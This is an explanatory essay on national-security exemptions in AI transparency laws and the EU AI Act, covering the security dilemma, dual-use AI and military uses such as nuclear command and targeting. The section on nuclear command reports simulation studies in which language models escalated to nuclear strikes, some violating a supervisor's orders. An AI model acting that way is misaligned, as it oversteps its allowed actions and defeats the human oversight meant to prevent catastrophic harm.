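# National-Security Exemptions in AI Transparency Laws and What Rival States Need to Know

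## Why a rival state cares how AI is used

A growing number of governments require public bodies or companies to disclose facts about the AI they build and use. A transparency law is any binding rule of this kind, whether the disclosure goes to the public or only to a regulator. Most such laws have a national-security exemption, which is a clause that excludes military, defence, intelligence or other security uses from the law, or lets officials withhold information about them.

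In the United States, for example, most federal agencies must publish a yearly list of their AI uses, called an AI use case inventory. The 2025 inventories listed about 3,600 uses, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, with none from the Department of Defense or the intelligence agencies. Air Force Times highlighted one entry, a Department of Veterans Affairs tool that listens to medical appointments and drafts the clinical notes. Patients have good reason to want to know about that tool, but a defence ministry in Beijing or Moscow would learn almost nothing from the entry about what the United States intends.

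Legislators wrote these laws mainly for citizens, patients and consumers, so the laws can serve their main purpose without reassuring foreign governments. It is unclear whether they also provide such reassurance. In international relations, reassurance means lowering another state's estimate that one intends to attack or coerce it. Nobody knows whether advanced AI could give one country a decisive advantage over the rest. But as Patell and Guest (2026) explain in *Demonstrating Restraint*, if rivals believe that American AI threatens them severely enough, they are more likely to take extreme preventive action, whether or not they are right. Patell and Guest also think modest measures could help, because a rival that is merely unsure of American intentions may need only a little more confidence to hold back.

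### The security dilemma

No authority stands above states to enforce their promises, so each has to protect itself. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), the classic treatment of this problem, defines the security dilemma as the fact that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy of that size could also raid another country's coast, cut off its trade and isolate its colonies. Germany had to take that into account whatever Britain intended.

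Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the military advantage, and on whether preparations for attack look different from preparations for defence. The second matters more for AI. A state with only forts, fixed guns and a small army to man them, for example, does not frighten its neighbours. When the preparations look different, states content with the status quo can recognise each other by what they buy. They also get warning of an aggressor, who must first build offensive weapons, which takes time and is hard to disguise. A ban on offensive weapons is then an obvious treaty for them to sign. Jervis thought that a clear difference "comes close to abolishing" the dilemma. He called the situation "doubly dangerous" when the preparations look alike and attack has the advantage, and saw something close to it in Europe before 1914.

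He acknowledged that offensive and defensive weapons are often hard to tell apart. At the disarmament talks between the world wars, the Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga held that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at", and the French foreign minister concluded that one could only enquire into the intentions of the country that held it. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft weapons, which seem purely defensive, because they covered its advancing troops. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, set stricter conditions, concluding that states can reveal their motives safely only when attack and defence look different and neither has the advantage. When defence has the advantage, every state tends to adopt defensive weapons, so a benign state has to make large concessions to prove that it is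 benign.

Jervis observed that a new railway near a border alarms neighbouring states more if it has no commercial value, because then only a military purpose can explain it. If the line carries paying passengers, its neighbours cannot tell from the track alone whether it will one day carry troops. The same reasoning applies to other technologies with civilian uses.

### One model, many end uses

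General-purpose AI, like a passenger railway, can serve both civilian and military purposes. The term covers any model that can do many different tasks without being rebuilt. Claude, a family of models from the American company Anthropic, is a well-documented example. Anthropic's *Carta Healthcare cuts clinical data processing time by 66% with Claude* describes a firm that uses Claude to search hospital notes, laboratory results and surgical reports for answers to questions such as whether a patient developed an infection within 30 days of an operation. Anthropic also reports that doctors at practices using another firm's Claude-based software get summaries of their patients' charts before each visit.

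Claude also works inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that the American military uses to generate targets, match munitions to them and assess the damage afterwards. In March 2026 The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) relayed a Washington Post report, based on unnamed sources, that Maven with Claude embedded in it was helping to find and prioritise targets in Iran in real time. The Decoder, citing the same newspaper, added that the system had suggested hundreds of targets and given their coordinates. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes a more limited role, in which Claude recommends no targets directly but coordinates Maven's other modules and makes the system easier for a human operator to use, while older components do much of the analysis. George Washington University's *Media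 Tip Sheet* (2026) noted in March that the Pentagon had not clarified exactly how it was using the model.

The model uses much the same skill in the hospital and in the command post. It reads a large, untidy body of records, finds what matters and puts it in order. A rival could not learn from test scores for that skill which of the two jobs the model was doing. The reports on Maven are consistent about the model's presence but differ over its end use, meaning the task people have given it rather than what it can do. A foreign general staff would most want to know the end use, because a system that picks what to bomb has very different implications for its country than an interface that saves an analyst some typing.

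Observers who cannot see what an AI system is used for may become suspicious. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers responded to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. Although AlphaGo only played a board game, these writers consistently connected the company's abilities with American state power.

### Distinguishability and integration

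In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask whether observers can tell military from civilian uses of a technology, whereas Jervis asked whether they could tell attack from defence. They point out that nearly all technology is dual use to some degree, so the label "dual use" by itself explains little about why states have managed to control some weapons and not others. They replace the label with two dimensions.

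Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use of a technology. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes:

- **Physical properties.** A battleship has armour and heavy guns that a cargo ship lacks, whereas a microbe grown for a weapon may be the same as one grown for a vaccine.
- **Development pathway.** Some technologies reach their military and civilian forms through the same equipment and methods, others through separate ones.
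- **Doctrine and deployment.** In the 1970s the superpowers kept nuclear missiles in underground silos and launched spacecraft from large sites above ground.
- **Speed of conversion.** The longer it takes to turn a civilian asset into a military one, the more time others have to notice.

They do not score AI on each of these attributes, but the attributes are easy to apply to it. A data centre that serves hospitals looks like one that serves an army. A military product may start from a commercial model, as Maven does. Armed forces do run AI on separate classified networks, but outsiders cannot see this difference in deployment. Converting AI from civilian to military use may take new instructions and a new data feed, whereas converting a shipyard would take months of refitting.

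Integration is how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy, and it affects how much an inspector would see by accident. Nuclear technology does a few important jobs at isolated sites, so an inspector in an enrichment plant learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft. Drones are used so widely that a visitor who comes to check one model may discover weaknesses in several others. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) argues that railways spread widely but had no destructive power of their own, that nuclear technology has that power but is under fairly secure government control, and that AI combines wide diffusion with the potential for destruction. Maven is an example of deep integration within one military. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything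 app*, reported an official's estimate that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. A foreign inspector who came to check one of Maven's functions would therefore be in a position to observe the others.

Low distinguishability means that outsiders need to inspect a technology closely, and high integration makes close inspection dangerous for the state that allows it. This trade-off between transparency and security recurs throughout the history of arms control. To test the idea, Vaynman and Volpe assembled a data set of 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution. Several changed character over time, so the data set contains 29 cases.

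| Type of technology | Cases | Outcome according to Vaynman and Volpe |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable, few uses | 2: long-range rockets from 1970, space technology to 1970 | Agreements, with few obstacles from the technology |
| Indistinguishable, few uses | 6, including nuclear and chemical technology | Cheating hard to detect, but states accepted intrusive inspections for nuclear technology |
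| Distinguishable, many uses | 16, including warships, aircraft and armoured vehicles | Many agreements, which relied on states' own intelligence or on restricted inspections |
| Indistinguishable, many uses (the "dead zone") | 5: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology from 1953, space technology from 1970 | Almost no agreements; the exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, had major verification problems |

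The technologies that moved from one row to another are better evidence than the totals, because more of the surrounding politics stayed constant. In 1964 the superpowers tried to freeze their missile forces. Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles shared boosters and launch sites at the time, so the Americans demanded extensive inspections of both, the Soviets refused, and the talks collapsed. By the early 1970s the missiles had gone into silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and stayed at well-known launch centres. American intelligence could tell them apart, so the United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Military and civilian satellites instead became harder to tell apart as they came to do similar things in similar orbits, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Détente also began and ended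 in these years, and Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology explains everything.

AI is not among the 24 technologies because Vaynman and Volpe leave out those that only enable or improve weapons, such as electricity. Their appendix does briefly grade a few of these, and it rates both semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. In their conclusion, they expect military AI to be indistinguishable from civilian AI, with any clue to its end use hidden in the code. They also expect states to refuse access to that code because it could expose so much else. Efforts to control military AI would then face "insurmountable challenges". As an alternative, they suggest rules about behaviour, whose effects others can observe, but a violation would be discovered only after the damage was done.

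This forecast comes from a theory, and the data contain no AI case that could confirm it. Vaynman and Volpe warn that adding the omitted technologies, such as electricity and railways, would exaggerate the effect they are measuring, because states never had much reason to limit them. Their study also concerns treaties that restrict weapons. A government that tells a rival what it uses AI for, without accepting any limit, is attempting something smaller, and the dead zone may be less of an obstacle to that.

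### The argument in steps

The case that domestic transparency does little to reassure other states combines these ideas with an observation about law.

1. Capability is ambiguous. The same general-purpose model can serve a clinic or a targeting cell, so a rival that knows what the model can do still does not know what its owner intends.
2. End use is informative. A rival that knew which tasks a state had given its AI could form a better estimate of that state's intentions.
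3. The end uses that threaten other states are, for the most part, military and intelligence uses.
4. Transparency laws exempt military and intelligence uses.
5. Therefore transparency laws leave out the information that would do most to reassure a rival.

Readers can check the claim about exemptions statute by statute. The argument depends more on the claim that end use is informative about a state's intentions, and Jervis's own examples cast some doubt on that. Peaceful states also select targets, because they plan for their defence. End use therefore narrows the range of plausible intentions but does not identify one. A rival that learned of an AI system for air defence would know its task but still have to guess at the plan behind it, like someone looking at Egypt's missiles in early 1973.

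Even if the laws omit what a rival state most needs to see, repealing the exemptions would not necessarily make that state feel safer. It might disbelieve the new disclosures, or believe them and find them alarming.

### A worked example

The difference between a civilian list and a useful disclosure is easier to see with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. All the figures below are invented.

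Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40% chance that a certain state is hostile, and the state then publishes a list of its civilian AI uses. A hostile state gives up almost nothing by publishing, so this example assumes that 90% of hostile states would do it, compared with 95% of benign ones. Out of 1,000 such states, 400 hostile and 600 benign, 360 hostile states and 570 benign ones would publish. The chance that a state with a published list is hostile is therefore 360 / (360 + 570), or about 39%, so the rival's estimate falls by roughly one percentage point.

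Next, suppose the state discloses something about its military AI that the rival can check and that would embarrass or expose a state with aggressive plans. If 20% of hostile states and 80% of benign ones would make such a disclosure, that is 80 hostile states and 480 benign ones. The rival's estimate of the chance that the state is hostile then falls to 80 / (80 + 480), or about 14%.

The result depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 0.90 to 0.95 for the list and 0.20 to 0.80 for the checkable disclosure. A government could publish ten times as many civilian uses and reassure nobody if a hostile government would be just as willing to do so. Checking matters for the same reason. If hostile states could fake the military disclosure, and 70% of them did, the estimate would fall only to about 37%. Patell and Guest raise the same problem about AI, arguing that an aggressive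 state will willingly accept the drawbacks of looking restrained and wait if the prize is large enough.

A rival can also learn from a state's silence. In the version with the checkable disclosure, 320 hostile and 120 benign states stay quiet, so a rival facing one of them should raise its estimate of the chance that the state is hostile to about 73%. The 120 benign states may have ordinary reasons for secrecy, but they look worse than before. The rival's average estimate across all 1,000 states is still 40%, because disclosure only sorts them into more and less worrying groups. If every state stays silent about military AI, the rival learns nothing from any one state's silence, and its estimate for each stays at 40%.

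The example also assumes that a state's hostility never changes. Jervis stressed that leaders cannot bind their successors, and Patell and Guest add that a government's aims may shift as overwhelming power comes within its reach. If one benign state in ten later turned hostile, the 14% chance of facing a hostile state would rise to about 23% for a rival that has to plan that far ahead. Even after a disclosure that no hostile state could make, that rival would still face a 10% chance.

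## The military and intelligence uses that matter most to a rival

The military uses of AI that matter most to a rival are those that make a successful attack on it more likely or raise the risk of a war starting by mistake. Four stand out: AI in nuclear command and early warning, AI that finds hidden nuclear forces or national leaders, AI for offensive cyber operations, and autonomous weapons together with AI that recommends targets. Most military uses would not change how safe a foreign government feels. Scheduling truck repairs with AI, for example, only makes an army slightly more efficient.

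A rival would want to know whether a military or intelligence AI system exists, what it is for, whether a human approves what it does, how large it is and what safeguards limit it. The importance of each fact depends on how the system is used. A government worried about an accidental launch cares most about human approval, but one worried that someone is following its submarines gains nothing from learning that an officer checks the software's results.

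### Nuclear command and early warning

Nuclear-armed states depend on a network of satellites, radars, computers and communication links to detect an attack and carry orders to their forces. AI in that network could search sensor data for signs of a missile launch, predict an enemy's next move, propose targets or draft options for a president. In the extreme case, it could order a launch by itself.

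A rival would mainly fear a mistake. If one state's warning software misread a harmless event as an incoming missile, that state might fire back at a country that had done nothing. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on nuclear command systems, describes how AI could distort the information leaders rely on and leave them less time to respond. A malfunction, an intrusion or a bias in its training data could also make its output false. Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) reports a warning from many experts, including former military officials, that corrupted data could "poison" a nuclear decision system and cause a hasty launch.

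Experiments with language models give some support to the worry about escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, played military or foreign-policy decision-makers for simulated countries. Their options ranged from trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. All five showed statistically significant escalation at the start, some of it sudden. Peaceful actions were still more common, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in twelve newer models, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders. All these models are now out of date, and a model playing a leader in a simulation is very different from a warning system with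 trained officers around it. The experiments mainly give a rival reason to ask whether anyone has put a language model where it could advise on nuclear use.

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a plan to connect sensors and commanders across the armed services. AI is meant to organise and analyse incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. Fujimoto and Benz point out that one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command into the same plan. AI may well process some of the information a president would act on, and outsiders cannot tell how much, but the plan is not evidence that software would decide on a launch.

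Therefore, even if a rival learned that a human gives the final order, it would still want to know whether officers see the sensor data or only the software's conclusion, whether a separate system has to confirm an alarm, and how many minutes the procedure gives officers to question the alarm.

### The Biden–Xi statement of November 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping addressed part of this when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*,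 2024).

The commitment covers only the decision to use the weapons. It leaves out early warning, the choice of targets, and any software that summarises a crisis and recommends a response. A president with six minutes to act on a machine's assessment would still satisfy the commitment. The readout also does not define human control or include any means of checking it.

Other governments have adopted wider wording. France and the United Kingdom promise human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", which would cover warning and advice. In September 2024 a summit on military AI in Seoul adopted a non-binding text on "all actions … concerning nuclear weapons employment", but Fortune (2024) reported that China did not sign it. The narrow wording in Lima may have been the most that China would accept. A US Senate committee's draft defence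 bill leaves some of the same gaps. It would bar AI from launch decisions but not from nuclear targeting, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

Attempts to build on the statement have had mixed results. A UN General Assembly resolution of December 2025 took note of the Lima commitment and demanded human control over nuclear command systems as a whole. It urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice, and to inform other states about their safeguards voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", so even a measure meant to reassure other countries had a security exception. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it, as did France and the United Kingdom, although the text took note of their own wider policy. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear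 Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China was not among the nine opponents, so it must have abstained.

Diplomats tried again in spring 2026, at the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Earlier drafts of the final document included language on AI in nuclear command. Only Russia opposed the language, and InDepthNews reported that negotiators then removed it entirely. The conference still ended without agreement, largely because of a dispute over Iran (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

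China and the United States have made more progress with each other. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Xi and President Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026, a Reuters report).

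Bessent's version is wider than the Lima commitment because it also covers conventional operations. A nuclear launch would presumably count as a major military action, but Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in the remarks Reuters reported, so at most he reaffirmed the Lima commitment by implication. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. In Shenzhen, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents also announced a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement contained no steps for managing those risks.

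A promise of human control reveals little about a state's intentions. A hostile state would make it about as readily as a benign one, because the leaders of both want to control their own weapons. But this shared interest also makes the promise easier to believe. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) says the Lima statement reduced concern that major powers might automate launch decisions and proved that they could agree on the subject at all.

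### Finding launchers, submarines and leaders

A nuclear-armed state deters attack by keeping enough weapons safe to retaliate after a first strike. One of the main ways to protect them is to hide them, which some states do by putting missiles on submarines or on trucks that move around a large territory. AI could make these weapons easier to find, because software can search far more satellite images, radar returns and underwater recordings than human analysts can, and it can combine clues that mean little separately. Similar methods, applied to communications and travel patterns, might locate the leaders who would order the retaliation.

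An example with invented figures illustrates the danger. Suppose a country keeps four missile submarines at sea, and its rival has a 50% chance of finding and sinking each one before it can fire. If the four chances are independent, at least one submarine survives about 94% of the time. If the rival's chance rises to 90%, that figure falls to about 34%. But the chances may not be independent, because a new detection method might expose either the whole fleet or none of it. In that case, a 90% chance of success leaves only a 10% chance that any submarine survives.

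The country whose missiles are being tracked does not know the true figure and has to plan for bad ones. It may build more missiles, or prepare to launch them on warning, before an attack lands. Launching on warning leaves less time to recognise a false alarm, so better tracking by one state can make the other state's early-warning system more dangerous to both. Missile defences add to the problem because a system that could never stop a full salvo might stop the few missiles that survived a first strike. Chatham House notes that China is already concerned about Golden Dome, the American missile defence project that Trump announced in 2025.

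Governments publish very little about how well they can track each other's nuclear forces. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 examples of military AI systems, based on public data from 2019 to 2024. The closest to a system for tracking nuclear forces is TRITON, an American sea drone that can travel on or below the surface and whose uses include surveillance and anti-submarine work. Its makers had demonstrated it but not deployed it. Navies also hunt submarines to protect their own ships, so TRITON's existence does not prove that anyone intends to use it against a rival's deterrent. The reports on Maven in Iran concern a country without nuclear weapons, and they do not show whether similar software tracks Chinese or Russian launchers.

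A rival would most want to know how many of its submarines or missile launchers the other side can track with AI, and for how long. Learning that most of them can be tracked would frighten it. Full disclosure would also show the rival which clues gave its forces away. It could then remove those clues, and the other side would lose the ability to track those forces.

If the tracking works badly, learning this could reassure a rival. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that policymakers who lack good information may overestimate AI weapons because they fear investing too little. But a state with poor tracking has little incentive to admit it, and if it did, its rival would suspect that a better system existed elsewhere. Knowing the purpose of the tracking would not settle the matter either, since a state might track submarines only to limit the damage from a war the other side started. A commitment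 to keep anti-submarine forces out of certain waters might reassure a rival more than any fact about the software, because the rival's navy could watch for violations.

### Offensive cyber operations

In an offensive cyber operation, a state breaks into foreign computer networks to steal, alter or disrupt something. AI could let a small team run many such operations at once. A state that discovers an intruder in its power grid often cannot tell espionage from preparation for sabotage, because the same access can serve both. Vaynman and Volpe place cyber weapons in what they call the "dead zone", where states find it hardest to agree on limits.

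Intrusions into warning and command networks are especially dangerous. An intruder might only be collecting intelligence, but the network's owner would have to consider that the intruder was about to blind the sensors or feed them false data. In a crisis, the owner might conclude that an attack had begun.

Much of what governments reveal about AI in this field comes as accusations. Biden complained to Xi in Lima about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure, though the readout does not link them to AI. Two years later Bessent said that "dangerous" Chinese AI models were being used in cyberattacks, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead. AsiaOne's report quotes no details about the attackers or their targets. Chinese officials could learn from such remarks what Washington suspects, but hardly anything about how American agencies use AI.

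Disclosing the methods would defeat their purpose, since the target would repair the weakness. A government could more easily disclose its rules. It might declare that it keeps AI agents out of nuclear command networks and that a human must approve any action that would disrupt a foreign system. A rival could not check this in advance. Catching an intruder in a nuclear network would discredit the promise, but a year without a discovery might only mean that the intruders were skilful. It is also unclear whether the understanding Bessent described covers cyber operations, because a government can argue that an intrusion is intelligence work or is not a "major" military action.

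### Autonomous weapons and recommended targets

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without further human action, whereas a recommendation system gives officers a list of targets and leaves the attack to them. Either could help a state strike faster and with fewer of its own soldiers at risk, so a rival may fear that the other side has less reason to avoid war. It may also fear an accident, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of an armed system on a border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. They add that a system tested only in temperate Europe might perform badly in East Asia, and that its operators might not notice because they cannot easily inspect how it reaches its decisions.

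The public knows more about these systems than about the other military uses, partly because armies have used them in open war. Simmons-Edler and colleagues class 14 of their 26 examples as deployed. These include Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, and the Lancet, a Russian drone that crashes into its targets. The Lancet reportedly uses AI-based targeting, and Russia has used it widely in Ukraine. Twelve of the 26 examples are American and only three are Chinese, and none of those three is classed as deployed. These numbers are a poor guide to relative strength, since the list is a set of examples and depends on what companies and armed forces choose to publicise.

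With autonomous weapons, a rival would most want to know whether a human must approve an attack, but the answer may not stay true for long. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, may switch between asking a human and acting by itself. The drone would look the same in both modes. A state could truthfully declare that its drones need human permission to fire and then change the setting on the first day of a war.

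With recommendation systems, the value of human approval depends on how many recommendations each person must review. An officer reviewing 300 targets in a ten-hour shift has two minutes for each. At 3,000 targets the officer has twelve seconds, and the approval may be little more than a formality. The American requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" sets no minimum, and Liang observes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. A binding international standard is not close either. UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with a watered-down agreement, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

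States could still reduce the danger of an accidental clash by revealing which armed systems near a border can fire without permission, how operators can stop them, and whom to call if one malfunctions. Chatham House proposed that China and the United States add AI emergencies to their crisis communications. The incident channel the two countries agreed on in September 2026 could serve that purpose if military officers have access to it.

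### When disclosure would calm and when it would alarm

Human control of nuclear launch is the best thing to disclose to calm a rival, because the truth is probably reassuring and a state can reveal the principle without making its weapons less effective. Submarine tracking is nearly the opposite, because if it works, the truth is bad news for the rival and revealing the details would ruin the capability. Disclosing the rules on human approval for cyber operations and autonomous weapons might calm a rival, but revealing the full extent of those capabilities might alarm it.

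The facts most likely to calm a rival are about accidents, and they reveal little about whether a state intends to attack. Facts about tracking and cyber access are more relevant to a possible attack, but an honest account of them could easily raise the rival's estimate of the danger. A government that abolished its national-security exemption would release both kinds of information, which complicates the argument that exemptions hide what a rival needs to see.

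Chatham House suggests a way for governments to talk without opening their own programmes. One state would share its assessment of a second state's new military systems, including AI, and explain why they worry it. The second state could then comment on or correct the assessment. The first state would disclose its fears rather than its capabilities, although it might also reveal what its intelligence services know. The second state's reply might be false, but that state would at least learn which of its activities caused the most alarm, which could help it decide what to disclose.

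### AI research inside companies

A rival could also worry about AI companies using their models to help develop better ones, which happens largely outside government. If that work became fast enough, one company might pull far ahead of its foreign competitors, and its home state might gain the decisive advantage that Patell and Guest discuss. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) for a form of deterrence in which states would respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. A government following this policy would need to know how quickly research was advancing inside foreign companies, or it might attack because of a rumour.

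Fujimoto and Benz point out that private companies drive the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. Companies have commercial reasons to hide their methods and rate of progress from competitors, so a national-security exemption does not explain why outsiders know so little about this research. Those reasons would remain even if legislators narrowed the exemptions for armies and intelligence agencies.

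For each use, the table lists the fact that would most reassure a rival if it were true and the rival believed it.

| Use | What a rival fears | What fact would reassure it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command and early warning | A launch in response to a false alarm | Humans decide on any launch, and a separate source must confirm an attack |
| Finding launchers, submarines and leaders | Losing the ability to retaliate | The tracking could not disarm it, or the hunting forces stay out of agreed areas |
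| Offensive cyber operations | Sabotage of its warning systems or infrastructure | Nuclear networks are off limits, and disruption needs a human order |
| Autonomous weapons and recommended targets | An accidental clash, or a faster and cheaper attack | A human approves each strike and has time to refuse |
| AI research inside companies | A sudden, decisive lead | Progress is gradual enough for others to respond |

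## The European Union: the AI Act's exclusion of military and national-security uses

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, is a regulation, so it directly binds governments and companies in all 27 member states. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, but most of its requirements apply to "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring, policing and emergency medicine. General-purpose models have separate rules. Under the Act, a system's "provider" develops and supplies it, and its "deployer" uses it at work.

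Article 2(3) excludes military and intelligence uses from the Act, so a foreign military would learn almost nothing about them from disclosures under the Act. Most research inside AI companies is also exempt, because Article 2(8) excludes development work done before a product goes on sale, whether or not the work relates to security.

### The wording of Article 2(3)

Under Article 2, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces in full, the Act does not apply "to areas outside the scope of Union law" and may not affect member states' legal powers over national security, even when a state entrusts a security task to a private company. The treaties already reserve national security to the states, so this provision mostly confirms an existing limit.

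The Act's main exclusion covers AI systems "where and in so far" as they are sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public body or a private company does the work. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain that the exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not on who runs it. A software company that operates a targeting system for an army therefore gets the same treatment as the army. By the same logic, a defence ministry has no blanket exemption. To claim the exclusion for AI that screens applicants for civilian office jobs, it would have to argue that this was a defence purpose.

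The guidelines take their definition of national security from the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. The definition covers the protection of "the essential functions of the State and the fundamental interests of society", including against terrorism, but not road safety or the running of the courts. The Act also applies to ordinary police work and to Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies.

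The last part of Article 2(3) excludes systems that are not sold or put into service in the EU but whose output is used there exclusively for military or security purposes. For example, if an American company analysed satellite images in Virginia and sent the results to the Polish general staff, the Act would not apply to its software.

### Why the legislators excluded these uses

EU laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the articles and guide their interpretation but cannot override them. The AI Act's *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives separate reasons for excluding defence and national security. For defence, it cites Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which protects the states' essential functions, and the special position of defence policy in the treaties. It concludes that public international law is the "more appropriate legal framework"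 for AI in the use of lethal force. For national security, it cites the member states' sole responsibility under Article 4(2), the "operational needs" of security work, and the national rules that already govern that work.

Neither justification has much to do with secrecy, apart from the mention of operational needs. The legislators mainly argued that other lawmakers should regulate these uses. But the alternatives to the AI Act require little disclosure. The law of armed conflict restricts how armies use force but does not require them to disclose what software they use, and the Council of Europe's AI convention has its own security exemption. The AI Act would not prevent any member state from passing a law that requires its armed forces to disclose their AI. To require this of all 27 member states' armed forces through EU law, legislators would first have to overcome the objection that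 the treaties give them no such power.

Recital 24 also deals with systems that have more than one purpose:

- If a company sells a system for both an excluded and a civilian or police purpose, the Act applies and the provider must comply with it. The army may still use the system, and its military use stays outside the Act.
- If someone uses a military system for a civilian purpose, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use. Whoever uses it that way must make sure that it complies.
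- If an army adopts a civilian system, with or without changing it, the military use falls outside the Act.

Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that developers who supply both civilian and military markets will have to build at least two versions, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. This seems too strong, since an army can use the compliant version. A company would need a separate military version only if the Act's requirements interfered with the military task or if it wanted to avoid the paperwork.

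### How national security entered the text

The Commission's original proposal, published in April 2021, excluded only systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. It did not mention national security, so an intelligence agency would have had no express exclusion to rely on, though it could still have argued that the treaties put its work outside the Union's authority.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added national security to the exclusion. Its agreed position of December 2022 excluded military, defence and national-security activities, whoever carried them out, and dropped the word "exclusively". The European Parliament's position of June 2023 kept the Commission's narrower exclusion for military systems. Negotiators from the three institutions settled the matter in the last stage of their talks, which produced a political agreement in December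 2023. The agreed article covered national security and applied regardless of the type of entity carrying out the activities, but it restored the word "exclusively".

France pressed hardest for looser rules. Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* describes how France engineered amendments, drawing on more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors and on accounts from people present at the negotiations. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of the investigation, *EU govts allegedly lobbied to dilute AI Act*, says that many other states joined in.

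The governments had at least two reasons, one of which was surveillance at home. *Automating Authority*, a report by the civil-liberties group Statewatch, describes a wider effort by interior officials to have "internal security needs" recognised in digital laws. Investigate Europe warns that police could now use AI surveillance on climate protesters by citing national security. The Commission's guidelines would make that harder because they keep police work under the Act, though much depends on how a government classifies a protest.

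The other reason was a dispute with the Court of Justice. In 2020 the Court ruled that governments could not avoid EU law by citing national security when they required private companies to act on their behalf. According to Vogiatzoglou, the member states responded in 2021 by writing a broad exclusion into a proposed regulation on electronic privacy. That regulation never became law, but the AI Act uses almost the same words.

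This history fits poorly with the idea that governments wanted to hide weapons from rivals. Military systems were outside the Act from the first draft, and nobody had to lobby for that. The dispute was over intelligence services, police and their contractors. France is the only member state with nuclear weapons, but published accounts of its lobbying concern surveillance of people in Europe.

### What an excluded system escapes

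The Act's most visible disclosure is a public database of high-risk systems. Under *Article 49* (European Commission), a provider must register itself and its system before putting it on the market, and a public authority must register its own use. Each entry gives the system's name and intended purpose. The public can search the entries by keyword, according to Mishcon de Reya. A provider must also register a system in a listed category if it decides that the system is not high-risk.

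Providers of high-risk systems must also write technical documentation covering each system's design, testing and human oversight. They must report serious incidents, such as major damage to property, within 15 days, or sooner if someone has died. None of these duties apply to systems excluded under Article 2(3).

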